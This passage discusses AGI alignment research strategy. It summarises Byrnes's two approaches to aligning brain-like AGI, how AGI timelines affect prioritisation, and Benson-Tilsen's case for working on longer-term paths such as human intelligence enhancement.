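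In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes outlines two kinds of plan for aligning a brain-like AGI, neither of which is ready to use. Developers could shape its desires directly, for example by making it want to follow the law or to invent a better solar cell. Or they could shape the reward function that produces its desires, by working out how human social instincts operate and giving the AGI something similar. He finds it encouraging that those instincts have made at least a few people wise and kind.

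He doesn't think it matters much for planning whether superintelligence is five years away or 25. People already plan that far ahead for pensions, infrastructure and the climate, and even if it were 25 years off, he would think it more likely to kill him than all other causes combined. This is a good reason not to ignore late dates, but it doesn't show that the date is unimportant. A researcher who expected AGI in five years would have to choose the plan closest to working, while one who expected it in 25 could start by training more neuroscientists.

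Benson-Tilsen draws a stronger conclusion from his pessimism about alignment. He thinks nobody could solve the problem within five years, so if AGI comes that soon, most work done now will turn out to have made no difference. He therefore argues that people who can't help in that case should work on what would help in 20 or 50 years. Christiano's weighting favors work on early AGI because it assumes that an hour of work achieves something even if time is short. If early AGI is almost certain to end in disaster whatever anyone does, work on that case has close to zero leverage, however neglected the problem is.

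Benson-Tilsen favours, among other projects, finding ways to enhance human intelligence. He argues that if alignment is too hard for people as they are but not for smarter people, having those smarter people a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. Their help would be useful on either path, but the project needs decades, and in the worked example most AGI that arrives that late is non-prosaic.
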